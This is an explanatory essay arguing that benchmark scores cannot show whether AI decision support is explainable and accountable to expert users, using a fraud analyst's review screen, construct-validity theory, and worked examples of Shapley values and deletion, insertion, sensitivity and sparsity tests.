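# Why technical benchmarks cannot show whether AI decision support is explainable and accountable to expert users

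## What explainability and accountability require, and what a benchmark measures

AI decision support is software that gives a prediction, recommendation or analysis to a person who then makes the decision. Doctors consult it about diagnoses, lenders about loan applications, and online shops about payments that may be fraudulent. Mistakes in these decisions can do serious harm, so buyers usually want the advice to be explainable and someone to be accountable for its consequences, as well as correct answers. Developers publish benchmark scores as signs of quality. To produce a score, they run the system on a fixed set of cases and mark its output by a rule. How far such a score can support a claim about explanation or accountability depends first on what those words mean.

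### One purchase on a fraud analyst's screen

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online retailer screens purchases for fraud. A model gives each purchase a risk score between 0 and 1000. The retailer's system automatically approves purchases that score under 500 (82.1 percent of the total) and rejects those over 617 (3.2 percent). A professional fraud analyst reviews the rest. She sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the rough location of the buyer's computer and the card's history, and she can approve the purchase, reject it, or escalate it to a senior colleague who may contact the customer. The retailer loses the goods and pays a surcharge if she approves a fraud, and may lose the sale and the customer if she rejects an honest buyer.

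In the researchers' experiments, some analysts' screens also showed a chart explaining the model's score. The format came from *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the same task. The model used 111 features, or items of input, such as the time since the last transaction. The researchers ranked the features by how much each had moved the score, kept the top six, and described them in plain language. Red marked features that had pushed the score towards fraud, and green marked those that had pushed it away.

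Suppose a purchase scores 560. The top red bar on the chart is the distance between the billing and shipping addresses, and the top green bar is the age of the account. The analyst notices that the parcel is going to a student residence in September and guesses that a parent is paying. Whether she should overrule the score depends on whether the model has already allowed for students. If she can work that out from the chart, it has explained something she needed. Learning only that distance counted against the buyer gives her accurate information about the model but doesn't help her decide.

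### Explainability needs a user and a task

A system is explainable to a given user if that user can learn from it why it produced an output, well enough for the task at hand. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four published definitions of an explainable system. Their wording differs, but all four include a recipient (a "target group" in three, an "addressee" in the fourth) and a context. The paper's own final definition of an explanation is stricter. It requires provably correct information that measurably helps a representative of the target group understand the matter, in a given context and for a given goal.

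Calling a system "explainable" is incomplete without saying which aspects are explainable and to whom. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) characterizes explainability relative to certain aspects and a certain group, and requires that the group have access to the explanation, not just that one exists in theory.

Some systems don't need any of this. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), who prefer the word "interpretability", exempt two kinds in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*: systems whose errors have no significant consequences, and systems for problems that people have studied and validated so well in practice that they trust the results. Postal code sorting is one of their examples. They argue that the need for explanation arises from incompleteness, which means that the problem as the designers posed it leaves out something that matters. They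 distinguish this from uncertainty, which statisticians can quantify. A score of 560 expresses uncertainty, but if nobody thought to represent the student residence in the data, that omission is incompleteness, and a more precise score would not reveal it.

### Accountability needs someone to answer to

Accountability is a relation in which an identifiable person or organisation must justify a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences. The idea comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) is one of several works that apply it to machine learning. Bovens calls the party who owes the justification the actor and the party who receives it the forum. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) lists his conditions. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct, and the forum must be able to question whether the information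 is adequate and the conduct legitimate. The forum may then pass judgement, and the actor must face possible consequences.

If the analyst rejects the student's parcel and her supervisor asks why, she is the actor and the supervisor is the forum. If she answers only that the score was 560, the supervisor has almost nothing to judge. The retailer is also an actor. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, point out that organisations have to justify analytical results to shareholders and regulators, which they found easier to do with simple statistical models than with deep networks. The model is neither actor nor forum, since Bovens's actors are people or organisations.

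The refused customer's role is less clear. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* includes people who have been harmed, or their representatives, in the forum. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) instead adds the public as a third party beside the actor and the forum, with courts often arbitrating disputes over harm. Either way, the customer needs to be able to demand an answer, and a company can have an excellent model without providing a way to do so.

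Explanations matter to accountability because an actor who can't find out why the system gave its advice will struggle to justify having followed it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that supporters of Bovens's approach consider transparency and explainability necessary for accountability but not sufficient. Under the reading of Bovens in *Accountability Capture* (2025), any record-keeping can support accountability where it helps someone give an account to a forum. The technical approaches surveyed in Kim and Doshi-Velez's *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, such as transparency about data, interpretable models and inspection of outputs after the fact, can all supply material for an account. But a log of risk scores doesn't make anyone accountable if nobody has the standing to ask for it.

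### Four audiences, one chart

A developer, the analyst, an auditor and the refused customer would each want different things from the same six bars.

The developer wants to find faults in the model. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) collects earlier studies in which model builders ask for detail on individual cases and features, which is roughly what the chart provides. The analyst is a domain expert, someone who makes the decision as part of her job, and she has perhaps a minute. Jesus and colleagues argue that, for users like her, the value of an explanation depends mostly on how useful it is for the decision. The analysts whom Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed said the charts pointed them to parts of the data worth attention, but they also wanted to know how the highlighted features fitted their organisation's past decisions and whether the information was accurate.

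An auditor usually cares about more than one purchase. Industry practitioners interviewed for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) described auditors as people who examine models from the legal side. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) describes examiners, who may ask why people made particular decisions, what part the system played, and whether it introduced bias. The customer wants to know why the shop refused her and how to contest the refusal. These audiences' interests can conflict. An explanation by analogy ("this purchase resembles these earlier frauds") might help the analyst, but it could expose other people's personal data if the shop sent it to the customer. A full list of warning signs would also help future fraudsters.

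These categories are rough. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* objects that lists of roles confuse what people know with what they need, since an auditor may want case-by-case detail without having a developer's training. Still, the groups differ enough that a successful test with developers is only weak evidence that a test with analysts would succeed.

### Numbers and written reasons

The chart is an example of feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the model's output. The best-known kind uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payout fairly among players. Here the payout is the score and the players are the features. An attribution describes only how the model produced its output. A long red bar beside the shipping address means that the address raised the score, but it does not show whether distant addresses are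 in fact a sign of fraud.

The other main form is written reasons. Some are attributions put into sentences. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (XAI means explainable AI), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed fraud analysts a score, a bar chart and short textual reason codes that their software derived from the same attributions. Written reasons can also explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of systems that detect fake reviews, contrasts this "account-giving" with "feature-showing" and recommends combining the two so that readers can check the prose against visible evidence.

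A prose explanation may give good reasons that the model never used. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output, while plausibility is how reasonable it seems to a reader. Some researchers accept a gap between the two. In *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly), the report of a 2025 research seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defends explanations that show why a conclusion is valid even if they do not retrace how the model reached it. Such an explanation could be enough for the analyst to settle one parcel, but it would not help her find out whether the model has been marking down students all month.

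### What a benchmark measures

A technical benchmark is a fixed set of cases with a scoring rule. Researchers test a system on these cases without anyone using its output to make a decision. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition that also requires a research community to take up the dataset and metric as a shared way of comparing methods.

To build a benchmark for the fraud model, a researcher could collect 1,000 past purchases from the review band whose outcomes the retailer now knows, and use those outcomes as the reference answers. She runs the model on each purchase, applies a scoring rule (one point for a match, say) and averages the points into a single figure. Her choices at each step affect what the figure means. About 15 percent of the reviewed purchases in Amarasinghe and colleagues' data were fraudulent, so a program that approved everything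 would score about 85 percent on this benchmark and catch no fraud. Similar choices are easy to overlook in published benchmarks. The three audits in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that linguistic conventions affected which answers received credit, and that documentation specified where the data came from more clearly than who the evaluation was for.

That example scores a model's answers, but other benchmarks score its explanations. Researchers rarely have a reference answer for these, because nobody knows the one correct explanation of a score of 560, so they usually measure a formal property of the explanation instead. One common test, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues include in their set, removes features in the order of importance that the explanation gives them and tracks how fast the model's confidence falls. A rapid fall suggests that the explanation identified the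 features the model relied on, so this tests faithfulness. Other researchers compare an explanation with one that a human expert produced, which comes closer to testing plausibility.

Neither kind of benchmark measures what a user has understood. Stumpf and colleagues' report lists the source of measurement for each criterion, which is the model for fidelity (another word for faithfulness) and the human for understanding.

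Benchmarks are still useful as a filter. The seminar's participants wanted researchers to check that an explanation is mathematically sound before running a user study. This is sensible, because an analyst who fully understands a false account of the model is worse off than one who is merely puzzled. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, industry and policy about how they used benchmarks, and found that a low score could stop a deployment but a high score did not guarantee one.

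### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of tests for explanations, according to who takes part and how realistic the task is. The field still uses their vocabulary.

- **Functionally grounded** evaluation involves no people. A researcher picks a formal property as a stand-in for quality and computes it, for example by showing that one method's explanations use fewer features than another's. Benchmarks that score explanations belong here.
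- **Human-grounded** evaluation puts people, often laypeople, to work on a simplified task. In "forward simulation" a participant sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output. This is a proxy task, since the real job is never to guess what the model will say.
- **Application-grounded** evaluation has domain experts perform the real task, or a close replica of it, with the system. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example is doctors making diagnoses.

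A benchmark that scores only a model's answers has no place on this list, because it does not test explanations at all.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded tests, which involve no human subjects, most appropriate once someone has validated the class of model, for instance in experiments with people. They also accept these tests where a method is immature or where experiments on people would be unethical. Much of the tests' authority therefore depends on earlier validation, which is often missing. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, cite a review in which only about a fifth of evaluations of explanation methods involved human subjects.

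The top level is expensive, but it is the only one of the three where a researcher can watch experts decide when to believe the system. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance. An analyst can over-rely on a very accurate model with a faithful chart, and neither kind of benchmark would detect it.

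### Two claims

The case against using benchmark scores as evidence of explainability and accountability consists of two claims, which people tend to run together.

First, a benchmark score does not logically imply that a system is explainable or that anyone is accountable for its decisions. Explainability involves a user and a task, and accountability involves an actor and a forum, but a researcher can compute the score without any of them. A system could outperform all others on past purchases and still have an interface that the analyst cannot understand, in a company where nobody is accountable for refusals. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure.

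The second claim is that, in practice, the scores do not predict well whether experts will understand the advice, use it properly and be able to answer for what they decide. This is an empirical claim and does not follow from the first, because a score can predict an outcome without guaranteeing it. If explanations with high faithfulness scores regularly turned out to help analysts, a retailer could choose among them by score and skip most of the user studies. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the question of which proxies suit which applications as an open problem, and only experiments can answer it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran one such experiment, with 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, and found that the standard scores for explanations did not predict how clear analysts found them or how confident they felt. The experiment covered risk models that use tabular data, and they caution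 that the results may differ for images and language.

The first claim is hard to deny but establishes little on its own, since even a trial with real analysts does not guarantee success with the next analyst hired. The second claim could be false for some scores and tasks, and it is the one that matters to a buyer who has benchmark results but no time for a trial.

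## The theoretical argument against inferring explainability from a score

It may seem too obvious to need an argument that a benchmark score does not imply explainability. But the weak points in the argument show what a benchmark would have to do to count as evidence, so it is worth setting out in full:

1. To call a system explainable is to claim that a given user can learn from it why it produced an output, well enough for a given task.
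2. A benchmark leaves the user out, or puts a fixed substitute in her place.
3. Two systems can therefore have equal scores even though a user can learn what she needs from only one of them.
4. So the score alone does not establish that either system is explainable.

### Testing the premises

If explainability were a property of the software alone, like its speed, almost every system would count as explainable. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) point out that someone could completely describe the inner workings of even the most complex AI program, although the description might be too unwieldy for any human to follow. They therefore count a medical system as unexplainable if neither the patient nor the people treating her can understand its reasons. Any definition that excludes complete but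 unreadable descriptions has to refer to what some person can understand.

It is more debatable whether benchmarks really leave the user out. Some compare explanations with ones that experts wrote beforehand. Others have a language model grade the text, a practice whose validity *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines. Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes something more ambitious. Researchers would ask the people affected by a system to judge hypothetical combinations of results, estimate from the answers how much each group values each metric, and build those values into the score. In simplified form the score is

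B = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + wₙMₙ

where each M is the system's result on one metric and each w is a weight derived from people's preferences. If fraud analysts care a great deal about faithfulness, then faithfulness gets a large weight. But its M still comes from running the model. The analysts have decided how much faithfulness counts, and nobody has checked whether they understood a chart. All of these designs bring in a person's earlier opinions or a stand-in for her, which is why the premise has to mention a fixed substitute.

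Explanations with the same score can differ in how much they tell the user. Suppose two versions of the fraud analyst's screen use the same model and the same feature attributions, but one labels the top bar "distance between billing and shipping address" and the other labels it "f_037". The analyst can learn something from the first version but nearly nothing from the second. A deletion test, which measures faithfulness by removing features, still gives both the same score because it uses only the numbers behind the bars, not the labels.

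Suppose S(x) is the score of system x, and E(x, u, t) is whether user u can learn enough from x for task t. If a newly hired analyst replaces an experienced one and sees the same screen, S stays the same but E may change. If it does, E cannot be determined from S alone.

A defender of benchmarks could reasonably propose specifying the user and the task and including more of the interface in the score, for example by deducting points for unlabelled features. This does narrow the gap, but someone must first watch analysts to find out which labels they need. The argument also does not establish how often systems with equal scores differ in explainability. If this happened in only one case in a hundred, a buyer could reasonably ignore it.

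### Construct validity

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social scientists' methods to computing. They call something that can't be observed directly a construct. Researchers infer it from what they can observe, and the inference always rests on assumptions. For instance, income is an easy substitute for socioeconomic status, but it misrepresents a wealthy artist with a small income. Construct validity depends on how well such assumptions hold. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and say researchers have to support claims about it with several kinds of evidence.

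*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) treats the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social-science measurement and separates four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things researchers can observe. The third and fourth levels are the measurement instrument and the measurements it produces. For explanation quality, a systematized concept might be that an analyst can tell within one minute which considerations the model has taken into account. A suitable instrument would be a short set of questions for analysts, with a marking scheme.

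Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Presenting the deletion test as a measure of "explanation quality" is an example, since the test measures faithfulness. The habit is common elsewhere too. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, in which more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave none. Slightly under half reported no validation of the construct.

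Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, four of which matter most for explanation scores.

A measure has content validity if it covers everything relevant to the construct and nothing else. A deletion test covers the match between chart and model, but omits whether the analyst can read the labels, whether a minute is long enough, and whether the chart bears on her question. Disagreement about the construct is also a content problem. The developer, the analyst, the auditor and the refused customer all want different things from an explanation, so a single score for its quality has to favour some of them over others.

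A benchmark that averages over 1,000 purchases also gives equal weight to a purchase that any analyst would approve and to the student's parcel, where the explanation could change the decision. The average can therefore be excellent even when the explanations fail in the few cases where someone needs them.

Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other, already validated measures of the same construct. Few such measures exist for explanations. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explainable AI overall in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but concede that the field has no obvious ground truth for explainability and no straightforward way to assess a method. Agreement between two unvalidated measures can be worse than no evidence. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its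 scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that also treat arrests as a record of crimes, and the agreement would hide the flaw they share. Similarly, two deletion tests with slightly different settings may agree because both query the model and neither involves a reader.

A measure has predictive validity if it predicts something observable that is related to the construct but not built into the measure. If an explanation score has predictive validity, analysts who see higher-scoring explanations should, for example, catch more of the model's mistakes. This differs from the usual machine-learning check that a model predicts well on new data, since a fraud model could pass that check without helping anyone catch its mistakes. A failure of predictive validity is hard to interpret because, as Wallach and colleagues note, the fault may lie in the definition of the construct or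 in the instrument. If faithfulness scores fail to predict how many mistakes analysts catch, the deletion test may be a bad measure of faithfulness, or analysts may need something other than faithful explanations to catch mistakes.

Consequential validity concerns what happens once people start using a measure. Many American school districts scored teachers by changes in their pupils' test results, and Jacobs and Wallach report that this encouraged teaching to the test. A vendor whose sales depend on a faithfulness score has a similar incentive to tune explanations to the test, even if this doesn't help an analyst. Jacobs and Wallach also worry that people will adopt a system labelled "fair" without examining it, and the label "explainable" carries the same risk. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports an argument by Babic and colleagues that explanations produced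 after the fact leave people with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better. A high published score may well strengthen that impression.

Wallach and colleagues hold that researchers have to re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context, and that the standard of evidence should be higher when the stakes are high. A score validated for fraud analysts at one retailer would need at least some new evidence of validity before a hospital relied on it.

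### Why a bad score is better evidence than a good one

If a chart misstates why a model produced its output, an analyst cannot learn the reasons from it. A system is therefore explainable only if its explanations are as faithful as the task demands, and a sufficiently poor faithfulness score can refute a claim that it is explainable. A good score shows only that the system meets this one requirement. The analyst may still be unable to read the chart, lack the time to read it, or need different information.

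Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent of explainable systems would pass a faithfulness test, and that 80 percent of unexplainable systems would pass too, because their charts are accurate but useless to the people who see them. A buyer who starts out thinking a system has a 50 percent chance of being explainable should raise that to about 54 percent if it passes, but lower it to 20 percent if it fails. This asymmetry depends on how many unexplainable systems pass, which cannot be worked out from theory. If only 20 percent of them did, a pass would raise her estimate to about 83 percent, and the benchmark would be quite informative.

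A low score also has limits as a refutation. Cinà and colleagues recommend against using unrealistic inputs when calculating approximate Shapley values, and deletion tests can create such inputs by removing features. A low score may then reflect the model's odd behaviour on impossible purchases. Nor does it count against explanations meant to show why a conclusion is valid rather than to retrace the model's steps.

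Faithfulness tests are still worth running early. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review of medical image analysis, lists instability, inconsistency between methods, limited fidelity to the model and insufficient clinical validation among the failings of current explanation methods. Computed tests can expose the first three before doctors spend time on an evaluation, but clinical validation requires their involvement.

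### Accountability is further from a score

Explainability depends at least partly on the software, whereas accountability can disappear even if the software, the screen and the analyst all stay the same. If the retailer closed its complaints desk, deleted its decision logs after a week and stopped asking supervisors to review refusals, every benchmark score would stay the same, and so would the analyst's understanding of the model. But the refused customer would have nobody to ask, there would be no record to examine, and anyone who decided badly would face no consequences.

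A low faithfulness score would refute the claim that a model is explainable, but an expert who uses the model could still be fully accountable for her decisions. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that what ultimately matters is whether people can explain the *decision*, and that they can sometimes do so when an opaque system plays a supporting role. Suppose the model only chooses which purchases an analyst reviews, and she then decides based on the evidence in front of her. She can justify a refusal to her supervisor without mentioning the model's reasons.

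One way to score accountability is to redefine it. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a review of methods and regulation, defines accountability as the degree to which every decision by a model can be traced to a specific version of that model. An engineer can compute this, and a retailer investigating a run of bad refusals would want the information. But its content validity is poor as a measure of accountability in the usual sense, because it leaves out the actor, the forum and the consequences.

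Benchmark results help with some kinds of challenge. Buijsman describes transparency schemes that disclose a system's goals, performance figures and biases, which could give people grounds for opposing its use altogether. An individual refusal is harder to contest on that basis. If the retailer has recorded the wrong address, the customer can object once she sees the data. But if the data are right and she objects that distance should not count against a student, she needs to know that it did count against her, which she can't learn from a figure for accuracy across all purchases.

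### The objection that every measurement uses a proxy

A defender of benchmarks could accept all of this and reply that the same argument would count against every measurement, since all measurements rely on proxies. Jacobs and Wallach show that even measuring a person's height takes assumptions about shoes, hair and posture. A trial with experts is a proxy too. On this view, a benchmark can leave the user out as long as its scores correlate with what users can do.

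This is correct, and it makes the dispute a matter of evidence. But an unspecified correlation is not enough, as a case from American healthcare shows. Hospitals wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and many of the models they used predicted the cost of each patient's care as a measure of need. Sicker patients do cost more, other things being equal. But Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with similar needs, because they had less access to care, so cost understated their need. Jacobs and Wallach report that when Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model, only 18 percent of the patients it selected for the programme were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy.

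To validate an explanation score, researchers would first need to measure an outcome for experts at work, such as the share of the model's mistakes that analysts catch. Agreement with another computed score would not be enough, and neither would analysts saying they liked the chart. Researchers would also need to show that the score correlates with this outcome across explanation methods, because buyers choose between methods. An experiment with only three methods provides just three data points for that correlation, even if it includes thousands of case reviews.

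Even if a benchmark scores terrible explanations lower than good ones, an explanation that scores 0.90 may not be better than one that scores 0.85, and most buyers will be choosing between two products with respectable scores. Researchers would also have to check whether the score tracks the quality of explanations when the model is wrong, and for groups it may treat badly, such as students, because an overall correlation can hide failures in these cases. They would have to repeat these checks once developers started optimising for the score.

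To gather this evidence, someone has to run the experiments with experts that the benchmark was meant to replace. Those experiments could still be worthwhile if dozens of retailers with similar models and staff could then rely on the score. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone has found a validated correlation between benchmark scores and results with experts, and how far it would hold for new users and tasks. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did not find such a correlation in their experiment with fraud analysts.

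### The objection that accuracy is enough

A more radical response is that explanations are unnecessary. In medicine, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that rigorous validation is a better safeguard than explanations of individual predictions. If they are right, a buyer can check whether the system is accurate instead of asking whether a score establishes explainability. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

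The philosopher Alex London, whose position Blackman and Veerapen discuss, as does Buijsman, makes a strong argument for putting accuracy before explainability. He points out that medicine has often relied on treatments without knowing how they work. Other writers in the review give acetaminophen and metformin as examples. In his view, choosing an understandable system that misses more disease means accepting avoidable harm to patients. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor may justifiably believe the output of a reliable process, but they mean more by reliability than a test score. A system that rated people's criminality from their faces would fail their standard even if it did well on a benchmark, because experts know that faces are not a reliable sign of criminality.

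There is also evidence that explanations can do harm. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that Ghassemi cites an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula. She thinks doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong. According to Cinà and colleagues, she and her co-authors accept that explanation methods can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour, but doubt that a user can judge an explanation of a single case. For example, a heat map on a scan may highlight a kidney without showing whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. Cinà and colleagues reply that health records are different because a doctor who sees that the model relied on blood glucose knows what blood glucose is.

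The main reply is that the model's accuracy does not fix the outcome when a person makes the decision. For a choice between two options, let *a* be the share of cases in which the model is right, *r* the share of its right advice that the person follows, and *o* the share of its wrong advice that she follows. Then

final accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − o)

A benchmark of the model's answers measures only *a*, the share of cases the model gets right. Suppose a model is right in 85 percent of cases, and an analyst follows 90 percent of its right advice and 80 percent of its wrong advice. She makes the correct decision in 79.5 percent of cases. With a model that is right in only 75 percent of cases, she would make the correct decision in 80 percent of cases if she still followed 90 percent of its right advice but only half of its wrong advice.

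Something similar can happen outside arithmetic. Buijsman describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85 percent accurate did worse, and spent less time and effort, than those whose system was 75 percent accurate. People can also rely too little on accurate advice. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with advice that was 86 percent accurate. They scored 53.9 percent with the advice and 55.5 percent without it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 percent of the time.

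These results show that accuracy isn't enough, but not that explanations supply what is missing. Buijsman admits that showing people feature importance has usually done little for their decisions. He suggests that the methods failed to make the systems understandable, since participants were no better at predicting the systems' outputs either. But if every explanation that doesn't help is dismissed as not a real one, no experiment could count against explanations. His defence is therefore reasonable only if researchers measure understanding separately from performance. His positive evidence is limited, though it includes two studies in which explanations designed to make the advice easy to check reduced overreliance.

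Cinà and colleagues argue that developers should validate every system thoroughly and can then consider separately whether its users need reasons, and that the choice between validation and explanation is therefore a false dichotomy. They would not require explanations for a tool that speeds up image reconstruction, but might for one that predicts complications if doctors have to evaluate the reasons for the risk. Others argue that validation in one place may not carry over to another. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but then received many unusable images in a Thai hospital with poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen respond persuasively that a hospital can discover such problems by comparing its patients and conditions with those in the developer's tests, and that a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong result.

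Much of the dispute is about what "validated" means. Doctors accept drugs they can't fully explain because tests in patients showed that the drugs work. The equivalent for decision support is a trial in which doctors use the system and researchers record what happens to patients. A benchmark of the model's accuracy is closer to a laboratory assay. Buijsman concedes that if people get better results with an opaque system, the argument from outcomes is no reason to prefer a less accurate but explainable one. But a buyer can't learn from the benchmark whether they will, so even someone who thinks explanations are unnecessary needs a trial with experts. Good average results also wouldn't give the refused customer a way to dispute the reasoning in her own case, which Buijsman counts as a separate reason for wanting explanations.

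## Computed tests of explanations

A developer can score thousands of explanations overnight without showing any to an analyst. Most established tests score feature attributions, because software can check these numbers against the model that produced them. Written explanations are harder to score automatically, and researchers now often use a language model to grade them.

### How Shapley values divide up a score

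A hypothetical fraud model gives scores from 0 to 1 using only two features, the distance between the billing and shipping addresses and the age of the customer's account. Its average score is 0.1 when it is given neither feature, 0.3 with distance alone, 0.2 with account age alone, and 0.8 with both. Adding distance first raises the average score by 0.2, but adding it after account age raises it by 0.6. The Shapley value of distance is the average of these two increases, 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.3 for account age, and the two values add up to 0.7, the difference between the average score with neither feature and the score with both.

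For a model with d features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's expected output when it has only those features. The right-hand bracket is therefore the change in expected output when feature i is added to S. The left-hand bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each ordering counts for half.

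Most models need a value in every field, so software can't leave out the account age without putting another value in its place. Zero would mean a brand-new account, which may itself be suspicious. An average is less odd but may not describe any real customer. Drawing values at random from past purchases can create combinations that never occur, and drawing only from similar purchases is hard to do well when there are many features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they choose the replacement value. All eight follow the formula, but they can produce different charts for the same purchase.

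Computing the values exactly is also infeasible for a realistic model, since 111 features give about 2.6 × 10³³ sets to try. The common program KernelSHAP samples some of the sets and estimates the contributions by regression, which introduces errors of its own. To keep these errors out of their comparison, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the contributions for each version, and checked its predictions against KernelSHAP runs with very large samples.

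### Scoring an attribution

In a deletion test, a researcher removes features in the explanation's order of importance and records the model's output after each removal. For example, a purchase might have a risk score of 0.9, made up of a base of 0.1 plus contributions of 0.5 from distance, 0.2 from account age and 0.1 from basket price. For simplicity, this example assumes that removing a feature subtracts its contribution.

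| Features removed | Score, largest first | Score, smallest first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.23 | 0.50 |

An explanation that ranks the features correctly gets 0.23 and one that ranks them backwards gets 0.50, so lower is better. In symbols,

deletion score = (1/d) × Σ f(x⁽ᵏ⁾), for k from 1 to d

where f is the model and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the purchase without its k most important features. The result is the same whoever reads the explanation. It also depends only on the order of the features. A chart that put the contributions at 0.30, 0.28 and 0.22 would get 0.23 too, although it would wrongly tell the analyst that the three features mattered about equally.

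An insertion test runs the other way. The researcher starts with no features and adds the most important first, hoping for a quick rise:

insertion score = (1/d) × Σ f(x₍ₖ₎), for k from 1 to d

where x₍ₖ₎ has only the k most important features. The correct order gives 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, a mean of 0.77, and the reverse order gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, a mean of 0.50.

Tests with the same name can differ in important details. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' deletion test tracks the model's uncertainty instead of its score:

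1 − (1/d) × Σ [H(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − H(x⁽⁰⁾)] / [H(x⁽ᵈ⁾) − H(x⁽⁰⁾)]

H is the entropy of the prediction, which is highest when the model assigns equal probability to fraud and honesty. Lower results are again better. If the risk score is a probability, the formula is undefined for the purchase above, because entropy is the same at 0.1 and 0.9, which makes the denominator zero. The formula suits cases where removing everything leaves the prediction uncertain.

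Perturbation sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly:

‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x)‖₂ / ( |f(x + ε) − f(x)| + δ )

The numerator is the distance between the old and new lists of contributions, and the denominator is the change in the model's output plus a small number δ to avoid dividing by zero. If adding a penny to the basket leaves the score at 0.9 but changes the contributions of distance and account age from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.3, the two lists are about 0.14 apart. With δ at 0.01, the sensitivity is about 14. An analyst who saw both charts would have good reason to distrust them. But a program that printed the same chart for every purchase would get a perfect score of zero. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore also calculate a similar ratio, which they call contrastivity, for pairs of cases that the model decides differently. A higher contrastivity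 is better.

Sparsity measures how far an explanation concentrates on a few features:

‖φ‖₁ / ‖φ‖₂

This is the sum of the contributions, ignoring their signs, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It comes to about 1.46 for the example purchase. It would be 1 if a single feature received all the credit and 1.73 if the three features shared it equally. Researchers usually prefer low values because they assume that a short list is easier to take in.

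None of the eight versions of the Shapley value did best on every measure. The versions with sparse and contrastive attributions did better on insertion but were more sensitive to small changes, while the stable versions did better on deletion. A retailer would have to decide which property its analysts need before it could use these results to choose a version.

### What the tests have exposed

Computed tests have been most useful for finding explanations that don't work. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps that are supposed to mark the parts of an image a model relied on. When they replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, erasing what it had learned, some popular kinds of heat map barely changed. Those maps could not have been explaining what the model had learned, however sensible they looked, and a doctor could not have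 discovered this by looking at them. Other kinds of map did change, so the test also separated better methods from worse ones.

The problem persists in later methods. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a later controlled study in which attribution methods favoured visually striking features, even ones that were irrelevant to the task or absent from the training data.

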